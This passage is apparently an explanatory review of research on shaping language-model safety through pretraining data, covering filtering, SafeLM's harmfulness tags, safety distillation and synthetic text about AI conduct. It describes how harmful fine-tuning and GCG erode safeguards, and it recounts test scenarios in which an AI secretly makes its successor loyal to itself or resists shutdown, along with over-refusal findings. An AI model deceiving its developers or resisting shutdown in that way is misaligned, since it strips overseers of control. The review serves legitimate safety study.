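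u · h′ − u · h = α × (u · v)

When u · v is 0.8, the other concept gets 80% of the push intended for toxicity, and when u · v is 0, it isn't affected. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept, ignoring sign. They suggest that a concept seen often in training gets a direction that overlaps less with others, so a developer can push on it with fewer side effects.

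To test this, they trained a tiny model on sequences from three artificial sources, each with four distinct patterns. The model had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. For N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap cannot be smaller than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)) = √(8 / 44) ≈ 0.43

Entanglement was around 0.8 for patterns from the two well-represented sources. It was higher for patterns from a source that supplied little text and fell towards 0.8 as that source supplied more text.

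The researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activity of each attention head in Olmo-1B to detect toxic text. Attention heads are components that pass information between tokens. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were about one percentage point more accurate on average than probes on the clean model. The number of heads with especially accurate probes rose more noticeably. That increase matters because the researchers steered only 30 of the model's 384 heads. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic for the 4chan model and six for the clean model.

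This evidence supports only part of the explanation. Toxicity became slightly easier for probes to detect in Olmo-1B, but Li and colleagues measured its overlap with other concepts only in the tiny model. Their steering results also complicate the claim about side effects. Medium-strength steering raised loss by 0.23 in the model trained with 10% 4chan text, but by only 0.12 in the clean model. However, toxicity fell more per unit of added loss in the 4chan model.

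The explanation also doesn't account for why the model trained with 10% 4chan text was the easiest to steer. Probes worked better on the model with 25% than on the clean model, yet the 25% model was harder to steer than the 10% model. Beyond some share, the model's stronger tendency to write abuse may outweigh the benefit of representing it more clearly, though the experiments do not test this.

### Filtered models that learned to refuse

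Rathi and Radford found the opposite for one kind of filtering. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter medical models, which were already trained to chat, to refuse medical questions while answering other requests normally. The medical questions came from HealthSearchQA, a set of common health searches, and the other requests from Alpaca, with medical ones removed. The researchers repeated the refusal training with three random seeds. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the models refused new questions from both sets.

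| Pretraining text | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Token removal | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the baseline | Almost none |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than other requests | Nearly as often as medical questions |

The model trained with token removal, in which a placeholder replaces each medical token, learned the rule best. The document-filtered model learned to refuse, but it hardly distinguished the questions it should refuse from those it should answer. In a second version of the test, the models learned to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, and token removal again did best. The document-filtered model did better than before and refused few ordinary requests, but it still did slightly worse than the unfiltered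 model.

A doubling also means the unfiltered model refused at most about half of the medical questions. The refusal training therefore worked rather poorly on that model, and longer or better-designed training might have narrowed the gap.

The task was also easier than the one developers face. A model could succeed by refusing anything medical, without judging whether a question was dangerous, and the other requests were general instructions rather than biology questions that resemble medical ones. A developer who has filtered out weapons biology would want the model to refuse questions about making a pathogen more dangerous but still explain how vaccines work. The experiment doesn't show whether token removal would help with that or increase over-refusal.

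A further test suggests that filtering might not make a model easier to steer. Rathi and Radford trained probes to separate medical from non-medical tokens, and filtered models did only slightly worse than unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But among models with 61 million parameters, token-filtered ones were much worse than both unfiltered and document-filtered ones at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Rathi and Radford conclude that a filtered model can learn to refuse a whole subject, but not to treat different parts of it differently.

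They still recommend combining filtering with other safeguards, and take the refusal results as a sign that pretraining and post-training safeguards can reinforce each other. They expect an advanced model that lacks knowledge of a subject to need long written reasoning before it can answer questions about it, which would give a classifier monitoring the model more text in which to spot a dangerous request.

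### Explaining the conflicting results

The three studies differ in so many ways that their results don't directly contradict each other:

| | Longpre and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 billion | About 1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Change to the text | Removed toxic documents | Added abusive forum posts | Removed medical tokens or documents |
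| Later intervention | Fine-tuning to recognise toxicity | Prompts, steering, fine-tuning and DPO | Fine-tuning to refuse |
| What they measured | Judgements about other people's text | Toxicity of the model's own text | Refusals of questions |

Rathi and Radford attribute the conflict to the difference between knowledge and conduct. Toxic writing consists mostly of words that also appear in harmless text, so a model has to learn from context what makes them toxic. Medical writing has its own vocabulary, and if a filter removes it, the model can learn a much simpler rule, which is to refuse whenever the input contains tokens it was never trained on. The result on neurology and infectious disease fits this account, because both subjects would be equally unfamiliar to the model.

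The account is still a conjecture, because nobody in these studies removed toxic text and medical text in the same way and compared the results. It also can't be complete, since the document-filtered model learned the refusal rule worse than the unfiltered one, even though document filtering removed medical knowledge too.

There is better evidence that the filtering method matters, because Rathi and Radford varied it while keeping the subject, model size and refusal training the same. Document filtering leaves medical words scattered through the remaining text. The model may then have seen too little medical text to form a clear concept of medicine, but too much for medical questions to be unfamiliar. If so, partial removal could be worse for refusal training than either thorough removal or none. The loss-masking result fits this idea reasonably well. That model could still read medical tokens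 as context, and it refused about as often as the unfiltered model rather than twice as often.

This may also help explain the results on toxicity, since Longpre and colleagues filtered whole documents. But removing toxic tokens might not have the same benefit as removing medical ones, because although slurs are easy to remove, insults made of ordinary words have no distinctive vocabulary to filter out.

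The choice of later intervention affects how much toxic text helps, but probably can't explain the reversal. In Li and colleagues' experiments, using 10% 4chan text lowered toxicity on Toxigen in every case, by about 2 points after supervised fine-tuning, 3 with a prompt, 11 after DPO and 20 with weak steering. Rathi and Radford used supervised fine-tuning, where toxic text helped least, so their result conflicts less with the toxicity studies than it first seems to.

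Model size is an unlikely explanation, because all three studies used models with between one and two billion parameters. Results could still differ for larger models. A more capable model might form a clear concept of abuse from the few examples a filter misses, and then cleaning the corpus would do less harm to later training. The narrowing gap in the medical probes suggests this, but Rathi and Radford ran the refusal experiment at only one size, and neither toxicity study tested its filtering or added text on larger models.

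## Rewriting harmful text and adding examples of good conduct

A developer who worries that a filtered model will not recognise harm can keep difficult subjects in the corpus and change how the text treats them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues did this on a large scale by rewriting risky web pages, adding refusals and moral lessons, and labelling harmful passages. They trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on the resulting data.

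### Making the SafeLM corpus

The researchers started with the corpus of SmolLM2, a small open model. The corpus includes FineWeb-Edu, mathematics, programming questions and synthetic text. The researchers gave each web document a safety score from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

GPT-4o-mini first scored a sample and gave a short reason for each score. For the full corpus, the researchers used two cheaper scorers: Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model given the same written instructions, and a small classifier trained on labelled examples. Each document received the higher of its two scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

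Some models were poor judges. In early trials, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure". The article had only joked that the sun is a glowing ball that sends out radiation.

The score determined what happened to a document:

| Score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 | Keep it unchanged |
| 1 to 3 | Rewrite it with context that explains the risks |
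| 4 or 5 | Turn it into a refusal, then turn the refusal into a moral lesson |

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the text using 12 templates, ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, and produced about 100 billion tokens. One original page was a picture-gallery entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how it relates to racism. The rewrite adds moral context that the original lacked, but its opening leaves out the place and date. Rewriting can therefore lose facts too, though probably fewer than deletion does.

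For the worst documents, a model wrote conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations, so that the training data would include refusals in varied settings. Llama then turned these conversations into articles, like those on educational websites, that explain why an act is wrong without anyone asking for help with it.

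### Tagging harmful passages

The last component is a tag, a special token that marks text as potentially unsafe. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length (about 50 tags per 1,000 tokens), and never in safe text. Because the model learns to predict every token, it also learns where tags are likely to appear.

The idea goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023), which trained models on text labelled with preference scores. These models, with about 100 million parameters, wrote less toxic text than models that learned the preferences through later fine-tuning.

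SafeLM uses the tag as a warning while it generates text. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each with possible next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. Maini and colleagues added a step before that final selection, which checks how likely the model is to produce a tag next after each extended answer and drops the half with the highest tag probabilities. The search then keeps the most probable of the rest.

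Suppose the model is completing the sentence "To get into your neighbour's house, …", and the program has four candidates for the next word:

| Next word | Probability | Probability of a tag afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| break | 40% | 30% | Dropped |
| pick | 25% | 35% | Dropped |
| ask | 20% | 2% | Kept |
| ring | 15% | 1% | Kept |

The program always drops half of the candidates, even when all of them are harmless, so it can discard good answers. When all of them are harmful, it still keeps some. Users of an open model can also turn the program off.

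### What each ingredient added

To test the ingredients, Maini and colleagues gave several versions of the model nearly the same post-training, which included safety examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. All of them then refused almost every harmful request in four standard test sets. The differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a harmless set of school mathematics problems:

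| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags | About 8% |

Training on safe text alone did worse than training on everything. The five-point difference could partly be due to chance, but it is consistent with the finding by Li and colleagues that training on some abusive text can make a model easier to detoxify.

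In Maini and colleagues' figures, the moral lessons lowered attack success by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for adding rewritten text to the safe subset, yet they describe the lessons as the largest gain. Because each row builds on the one above it, the experiment does not show how well moral lessons would work without refusals, or whether more refusals would have worked just as well.

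The tags helped mainly because they were used in pretraining. When the researchers introduced tags only during instruction fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%.

Safety data also changed the base model's behaviour before any post-training. When the researchers gave base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete, attacks succeeded 44% of the time after standard pretraining and 11% of the time after safety pretraining.

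### Capability and over-refusal

The safety data made little difference to performance on nine general tests. Average accuracy was 42.8% with raw text, 42.7% with safe text only, 43.5% with rewriting added, and 42.9% with refusals and moral lessons also added. The comparison does not include a model trained with tags.

Three of the nine tests could hardly have revealed a loss of ability, because all four models scored so low on them. The models scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 19% to 21% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%. They solved at most 7.7% of the GSM8K problems. The other tests are more informative. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35.2% with raw text to 33.3% with the full set of untagged safety data, while accuracy on Winogrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, rose from 57.5% to 60.6%. These results suggest no large loss of general ability in a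 small model, but they are weak evidence about harder skills such as mathematics.

The paper contradicts itself on over-refusal. Its introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", but its results section reports no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini judged answers to 300 harmless requests on controversial subjects and rated the safety-pretrained models at least as helpful as the standard one.

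A later experiment by members of the same team, reported in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), may explain the difference. Models that received safety data early complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary sampling. With tag-guided search, they refused them slightly more often, although their answers were more often helpful. Over-refusal may therefore come mostly from the search rather than the training text. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, where few questions resemble harmful ones, so the test would miss many mistaken refusals.

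### SafeLM compared with a stronger model

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the best outside test of SafeLM. They asked whether "native safety", meaning safety that a model acquires in pretraining, lasts and whether other models can acquire it. They compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, which also has 1.7 billion parameters, after both had undergone safety post-training. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K.

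SafeLM's average attack success rate rose only from 0.16% to 0.80%, while SmolLM2's rose from 2.58% to 14.16%. This supports the claim that the effects of safety pretraining last, though 14.16% is much lower than the 38.8% Maini and colleagues reported for their raw-text model. Both teams used GSM8K and the same four sets of harmful requests, so how much safety a model loses must depend heavily on the model and the training settings.

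SafeLM was much less capable, with an average accuracy of 27.4% on four general tests compared with 48.0% for SmolLM2. Shang and colleagues treat this as a possible cost of safety pretraining. But the raw-text model in *Safety Pretraining* scored 27.4%, 18.8%, 7.0% and 57.5% on the same four tests, which gives an average of

(27.4 + 18.8 + 7.0 + 57.5) / 4 ≈ 27.7%

A model trained without safety data was about as weak as SafeLM. The gap between SafeLM and SmolLM2 probably reflects other differences in pretraining, such as the amount of training text. Testing conditions may have differed between the two papers, but comparing the matched models gives no evidence that safety data caused a 20-point loss.

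### Passing safety on to another model

Pretraining a new model for safety is expensive, so Shang and colleagues tried to transfer SafeLM's safety to existing models. They used distillation, with SafeLM as the teacher and an existing model as the student. In the version that worked best, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for each next token. If p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's, training reduces

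difference = sum over v of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Suppose the student would begin an answer with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities are 10% and 90%. The difference is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 1.36

It falls to 0 when the two models agree. Shang and colleagues gave this part of the training a weight of 0.7 and gave ordinary instruction and safety examples, which preserve the student's abilities, a weight of 0.3.

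| Model | Attack success before mathematics training | Attack success after | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, safety post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, trained on answers that SafeLM wrote | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, corrected by SafeLM on its own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

All of the students looked safe before the mathematics training, but only the one whose own answers SafeLM had corrected stayed fairly safe afterwards. This is probably because SafeLM's answers rarely begin harmfully, so they give a student little practice at recovering from a harmful start. When the student writes the answers, SafeLM can correct the student's mistakes where they occur.

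The method also worked on larger models from another family, though less well. After mathematics training, the attack success rate for Llama 3 8B was 11.9% with distillation and 16.7% with safety post-training alone. Shang and colleagues had to align the teacher's tokens with the student's because the two models divide words differently. When they paired tokens only by position, a three-billion-parameter student was less safe than with safety post-training alone.

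Transferred safety does not withstand a determined attack. The researchers replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on similar harmful questions. With 10% harmful data, attack success was 51.0% for the distilled SmolLM2 and 57.4% for the post-trained one. At 20% and above, the two were about equal. Safety pretraining makes an open model harder to corrupt, but not tamper-proof. SafeLM was much more resistant than either SmolLM2 model, with attack success of 23.2% at 20% harmful data, but this rose to 40.8% at 40%.

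### When to introduce safety data

The SafeLM recipe introduces safety data at the start of pretraining. To test whether this timing is best, Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text, refusals and other safety data to three models, one at the start, one after 20% of the tokens and one after 60%. Until then, the two later models trained only on text judged safe. A fourth model trained only on such text throughout.

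The best time to start adding safety data depended on how the model generated its answers. Under ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that started receiving safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. With tag-guided search, starting immediately was generally best, perhaps because the search depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, which gets stronger with more training.

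Probes of the models' internal activity support this explanation, because they separated safe from harmful text best in models that had seen tags from the beginning. However, one result does not fit. Models with tag-guided search resisted GCG, the string-searching attack, much better when safety data arrived after 20% or 60% of pretraining than when it was present from the start. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge before it can benefit from safety data, but they did not test this.

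The models differed in the amount of safety data as well as its timing, because a later start leaves less room for it. A model that starts at 20% of training has 480 billion tokens left, and one that starts at 60% has 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not always produce a safer model, so the amount cannot explain everything. Giving every model the same amount at different times would separate the two effects better.

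The capability results are also hard to interpret. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2% with an immediate start, 36.7% with a start at 20%, 35.6% with a start at 60% and 36.1% with safe text only. Most of the difference comes from TriviaQA, where accuracy was 12.7% with an immediate start but about 6% with a start at 60% or no safety data. Rewritten pages may have preserved facts that the safe subset left out. But the evidence for this benefit is inconsistent, because in Maini and colleagues' earlier experiment the model trained only on safe text scored 34.6% on TriviaQA, almost the same as the raw-text model.

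### Learning to recover from a harmful beginning

Rewriting a whole document removes its harmful beginning along with its harmful end. Training data made this way contains few examples of harmful text followed by a safe continuation, although a user may give the model harmful text to continue.

Researchers at Meta tried to provide this practice in Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. Their method, Self-Improving Pretraining, leaves the beginning of a passage unchanged and changes only the next 128 tokens. For each passage, it can choose among three kinds of continuation:

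1. The original text.
2. A safer version written by a model that has already had post-training.
3. One or more attempts by the model in training.

A second model judges the original text, the rewritten text and the training model's own attempts for safety and quality. The model in training then learns from the best candidate, or from the contrast between the best and the worst. The original and rewritten text are usually chosen early on, when the model's own attempts are poor, but its attempts are chosen more often as it improves.

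Tan and colleagues used models with 1.4 billion parameters. They measured safety on five sets of prompts and text quality by how often a judge preferred a model's writing to that of an existing Llama base model. When they trained models from scratch, the results were:

| Training method | Safety score | Preferred to the existing model on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.2 | 1.3% |
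| Rewritten continuations | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| The better of a rewrite and the model's own attempt | 97.5 | 32.4% |

Rewriting alone accounted for 11.5 of the 12.3 points gained in safety. The judge added little safety but greatly improved the writing.

The safety scores can be misleading because a model can score well by writing nonsense. The existing Llama model scored only 76.9 for safety, lower than the model trained from scratch on original text, although judges almost always preferred Llama's writing. In another test, the researchers trained a model on its own attempts without a judge, and it ended up producing meaningless but safe strings of words and symbols.

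The experiment with continued pretraining is more convincing, since safety and quality improved together. The full method raised the existing Llama model's safety score from 76.9 to 91.1, and judges preferred the new model's writing 73.6% of the time. Average accuracy on general tests rose from 47.6% to 49.1%. Continued training on a cleaner corpus barely changed the safety score, which was 77.0. However, the full method takes much more compute than ordinary pretraining, because the model writes 16 continuations of each passage and another model judges them.

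### Text about how AI systems behave

Developers can also add text about AI systems. The web contains a lot of fiction and commentary in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model that learns to play an "AI assistant" might base its behavior on this writing, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of better text in a stage called midtraining. One model was trained on the ordinary mix. For another, they used a word list to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the web documents. Two more were trained on the ordinary mix with about 1% synthetic text added, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

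Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions used to measure conduct, basing them on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad action.

Most of the questions came from articles and similar sources. For each of these, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents describing good conduct in similar situations and about as many describing bad conduct. They generated none for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. They then gave all four models the same post-training and told each one that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant:

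| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding examples of good conduct worked far better than removing text about AI. It also lowered scores on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised specific answers. After post-training, the gap between the ordinary model and the one trained on good conduct shrank from 36 points to 25, so about two-thirds of the effect remained.

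The model trained on bad conduct did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to correct in later training, much as Li and colleagues found with abusive text. But when Tice and colleagues added the same kind of text only near the end of pretraining, the model still chose the bad action 43% of the time after post-training, so developers should not rely on this effect.

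Examples of good conduct also worked when they were added late in training. The researchers trained one finished base model on a further billion tokens, half of them about good conduct. After post-training and without the instruction to be harmless, it scored 15%, compared with 13% for the model that had seen such text throughout. The late training used about a tenth as much synthetic text, and a developer could apply it to an existing model.

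The added text slightly lowered general ability. After post-training, average accuracy on seven tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% for the model trained on examples of good conduct throughout, and 47% for the models given them late in training. Much of the four-point fall came from ARC Easy and PIQA, where accuracy fell by 11 points on each test. Neither drop appeared when the researchers added the examples to the corpus without other text about AI, though accuracy on mathematics fell further. The differences may be partly chance. Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs because training a single model took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips.

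### Which examples worked

Tice and colleagues also tried 5,219 long stories in which an AI system behaves well, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories lowered misalignment scores much less than the documents written around the test situations. Many of a story's tokens go to plot and scenery, and the AI character rarely has to decide whether to deceive its developers. The more effective documents explained directly what an AI system would do in such a case and why it would reject the alternative.

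This limits how far the 9% score generalises. The textbook questions were new, but they had the same format, came from the same question writer and concerned similar dangers. A model might learn how an AI system should answer questions about power and deception without becoming more honest in other situations. On broad personality tests, the four models differed little in traits such as openness and agreeableness. They differed more in traits such as psychopathy, but most of those differences disappeared after post-training.

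### What a two-option question can measure

Guessing between two options gives a misalignment score of 50%, so a score of 45% does not mean that a model prefers bad conduct nearly half the time. Suppose a model guesses on a share g of the questions and picks the bad action on a share m of the rest. Its score is

score = g × 50% + (1 − g) × m

If it guesses on 80% of the questions and chooses badly on a quarter of the others, its score is

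0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45%

If the model becomes better at reading the questions and guesses on only 20% of them, its score falls to 30%, although its preferences have not changed. The fall from 45% to 31% after the researchers removed text about AI could therefore partly reflect a change in how often the model guessed. The 9% score is harder to explain this way, because a model must usually recognise the good action and pick it to score that low.

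Tice and colleagues tried to limit the effect of question format by asking each question in four wordings and with the options in both orders, and by first training the models on other multiple-choice questions. This makes the scores more reliable as measures of how a model answers such questions, but the answers may not predict what it would do. A model may choose "accept the shutdown" on a test because texts about good AI systems end that way, and still resist when a long task gives it a reason to keep running. The researchers say their models were too weak for realistic tests with tools and many steps.

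Ordinary open models can score as well as the one trained on good conduct. After their own developers' post-training, and with the same instruction to be harmless, OLMo 2 7B scored 8% and OLMo 3 7B scored 13%, so better post-training might achieve much of the same improvement on these questions. The added text also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly in many other areas. A low score on the questionnaire therefore did not mean that good conduct would persist after that kind of training.

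SafeLM's attack success rates come closer to measuring conduct, because they are based on text the model wrote. But they also cover only single replies to obvious requests for harm. None of these experiments tested whether a model would behave well throughout a long task in which nobody asks it to do anything wrong.

### Adding text to suppress knowledge

Adding text has been less useful for removing knowledge than for changing conduct. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding false biology documents brought no clear benefit over filtering alone. The documents could have made correct answers harder to restore by teaching the models wrong ones. They may have failed to do this partly because the filtered models had little knowledge left to displace. Someone can also still teach the model the truth by later retraining it on accurate papers.

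Shang and colleagues had more success using a filtered model as a teacher. They used their distillation method to train Zephyr 7B to match the Deep Ignorance model's predictions on biology text, and compared the result with unlearning by RMU. Training both versions on school mathematics then raised accuracy on the biology questions from 28.1% to 36.3% with RMU, but only from 31.3% to 32.0% with distillation.

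However, the distilled model had a lower average on general tests, 51.4% compared with 56.9% for RMU. Mathematics problems also contain no biology, so the test shows only that ordinary fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back by accident. *Deep Ignorance* used a much harder test, retraining on biology papers.

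## What developers do with their training data, and what they disclose

Large developers commonly filter pretraining text for safety. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists data filtering among the usual ways to keep a model from gaining dangerous abilities. But developers publish so little about their filters that outsiders can rarely judge how well they work.

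### What developers report

OpenAI is most specific about gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says the company used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, which flags harmful text, to screen that model's data for child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

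*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which examines what gpt-oss could do after malicious retraining, mentions a second measure. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. This is much milder than filtering. If OpenAI dropped documents at random, a fact that appeared in three of them would still have had a chance of

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

of remaining in the data.

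OpenAI gives less detail about GPT-6 Astra, a closed model from September 2026. In its public summary of Astra's training content, OpenAI writes that public datasets went through "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training". In a separate safety overview, it attributes Astra's better alignment partly to the composition of the model's pretraining data, without specifying what changed. This suggests that OpenAI now uses pretraining text to shape how its models behave as well as to limit what they know.

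Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, intended to make both the base model and the assistant less likely to produce harmful content. Google also lists the subjects its safety policies cover, including child abuse and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, but it presents these policies as rules for the finished models, so they do not show what the filter removed.

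Anthropic's published evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues measured how filtering affected research models. The results do not show what text Anthropic removed before training its Claude models.

Reflection, which makes Beam, plans to add detection "for individual harms" to its pretraining filters, which suggests that Beam's filters did not specifically screen for weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* contains no figures in its section on pretraining filters, but it gives far more detail about post-training. It states that safety examples made up 1.6% of the example answers used to train Reflection's dedicated safety model. Safety tasks had a 5% weight in that model's reinforcement learning, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one.

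In the table, "not stated" means that the developer's passage on filtering gives no such detail:

| Developer and model | What the developer removed | Method | Amount | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially hazardous biology | Filters from GPT-4o; smaller biology datasets | Filters: not stated; several biology datasets: about half | Ineffective, in a study that Casper and colleagues cite |
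| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Text that failed "safety filtering"; some personal information | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, Gemma 3 | Text that could lead to harmful output | Not stated | "Considerable" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, research models | Information on weapons of mass destruction | Fine-tuned classifier | Varied by threshold | Margin over guessing on WMDP fell by a third |
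| Reflection, Beam | Duplicates, sexual and similar material, personal information | Automated filters | Not stated | Not stated |

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a position paper on how people could misuse safety methods, cites Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 when describing established practices. These include removing duplicates, personal information, and sites with unsafe or adult content. They resemble Beam's filters more than a filter for weapons knowledge.

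Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, recommends that other developers filter their training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines Z.AI wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, calls the curation of training data "the leading candidate" among protections that take effect before a model exists. Its example from Z.AI's own practice is the staged release of GLM-5.3 rather than data filtering. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then access widened, and Z.AI published the weights last.

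Developers of biological models describe more exactly what they leave out. Evo 2's developers excluded certain viral genomes, and ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* calls filtering "the safeguard of choice" for such models. These filters are easier to describe because sequence databases usually record which organism a sequence comes from, while dangerous paragraphs on the web have no comparable label.

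### Why outsiders cannot compare filters

A developer can describe very different filters in the same words. Two versions of the Deep Ignorance filter removed 0.94% and 8.42% of pretraining documents, and a developer using either one could say it had "filtered hazardous biology".

The two figures that Casper and colleagues often found missing from model cards, for the amount of data removed and the computing spent on filtering, would help but would not be enough. The experiments on filtering suggest that outsiders would need at least the following:

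| Information | What it would help outsiders judge |
|---|---|
| Share of text removed, by subject | Whether the filter was narrow or broad |
| Recall and precision on samples of the real corpus | How much dangerous text remained, and how much ordinary science the filter removed |
| When filtering began | Whether the model had already learned the subject |
| What replaced the removed text | Whether the model is likely to be weaker in neighbouring subjects |
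| Scores of a matched unfiltered model | How much of the model's ignorance is due to the filter |

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) treats pretraining filtering as one of five current safeguard practices, alongside post-training, monitoring, access control and pre-release testing. Outsiders can check some of these directly, for example by sending a model harmful requests and counting its refusals. They can also test what a filtered model knows, but they can't tell whether the filter caused a low score without a matched model trained on unfiltered data.

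Such tests provide little evidence about a filter's effect. Beam, for example, answered 48.5% of the questions on a molecular biology test exactly right, 15.5 points above a reference score for human experts, and ranked eighth among 13 models. The ranking can help someone decide whether Beam adds to existing risks, but it provides no evidence about what Reflection's filters achieved.

A matched model would be expensive. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on H100 chips to train the larger gpt-oss model. At $4 an hour, the price that Maiwald and colleagues assume, an unfiltered copy would cost

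2.1 million × $4 = $8.4 million

The smaller gpt-oss model needed just over a tenth as many hours, so an unfiltered copy would cost a little under $1 million. A developer could publish this cheaper comparison, though it might not predict the effect on the larger model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Developers therefore have a reason to test filters on smaller models first, and they could publish those results too.

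Developers also have reasons to withhold some details. A list of blocked terms or removed documents could help someone find the dangerous text, and competitors might learn how a company builds its corpus. Neither concern applies much to the percentage of text removed or to a pair of test scores.

### Open and closed models

The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because few other safeguards still work after release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

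O'Brien and colleagues, in an article for the research group EleutherAI, argue that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when users reach a model through channels its developer monitors. Bengio and colleagues call data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". Tse and colleagues go further, writing that a downstream user cannot reactivate an ability the model never learned. That is literally true, but users can still teach the model the missing material, and the retraining experiments show that this sometimes takes little training.

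One skilled group can also do that work for everyone else. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. A team could likewise retrain a filtered model on dangerous text and publish it. A filter therefore protects best when few groups have both the data and the motive to restore the knowledge, or when those that do keep the result to themselves. The largest models have some further protection because running and retraining them takes substantial computing and expertise.

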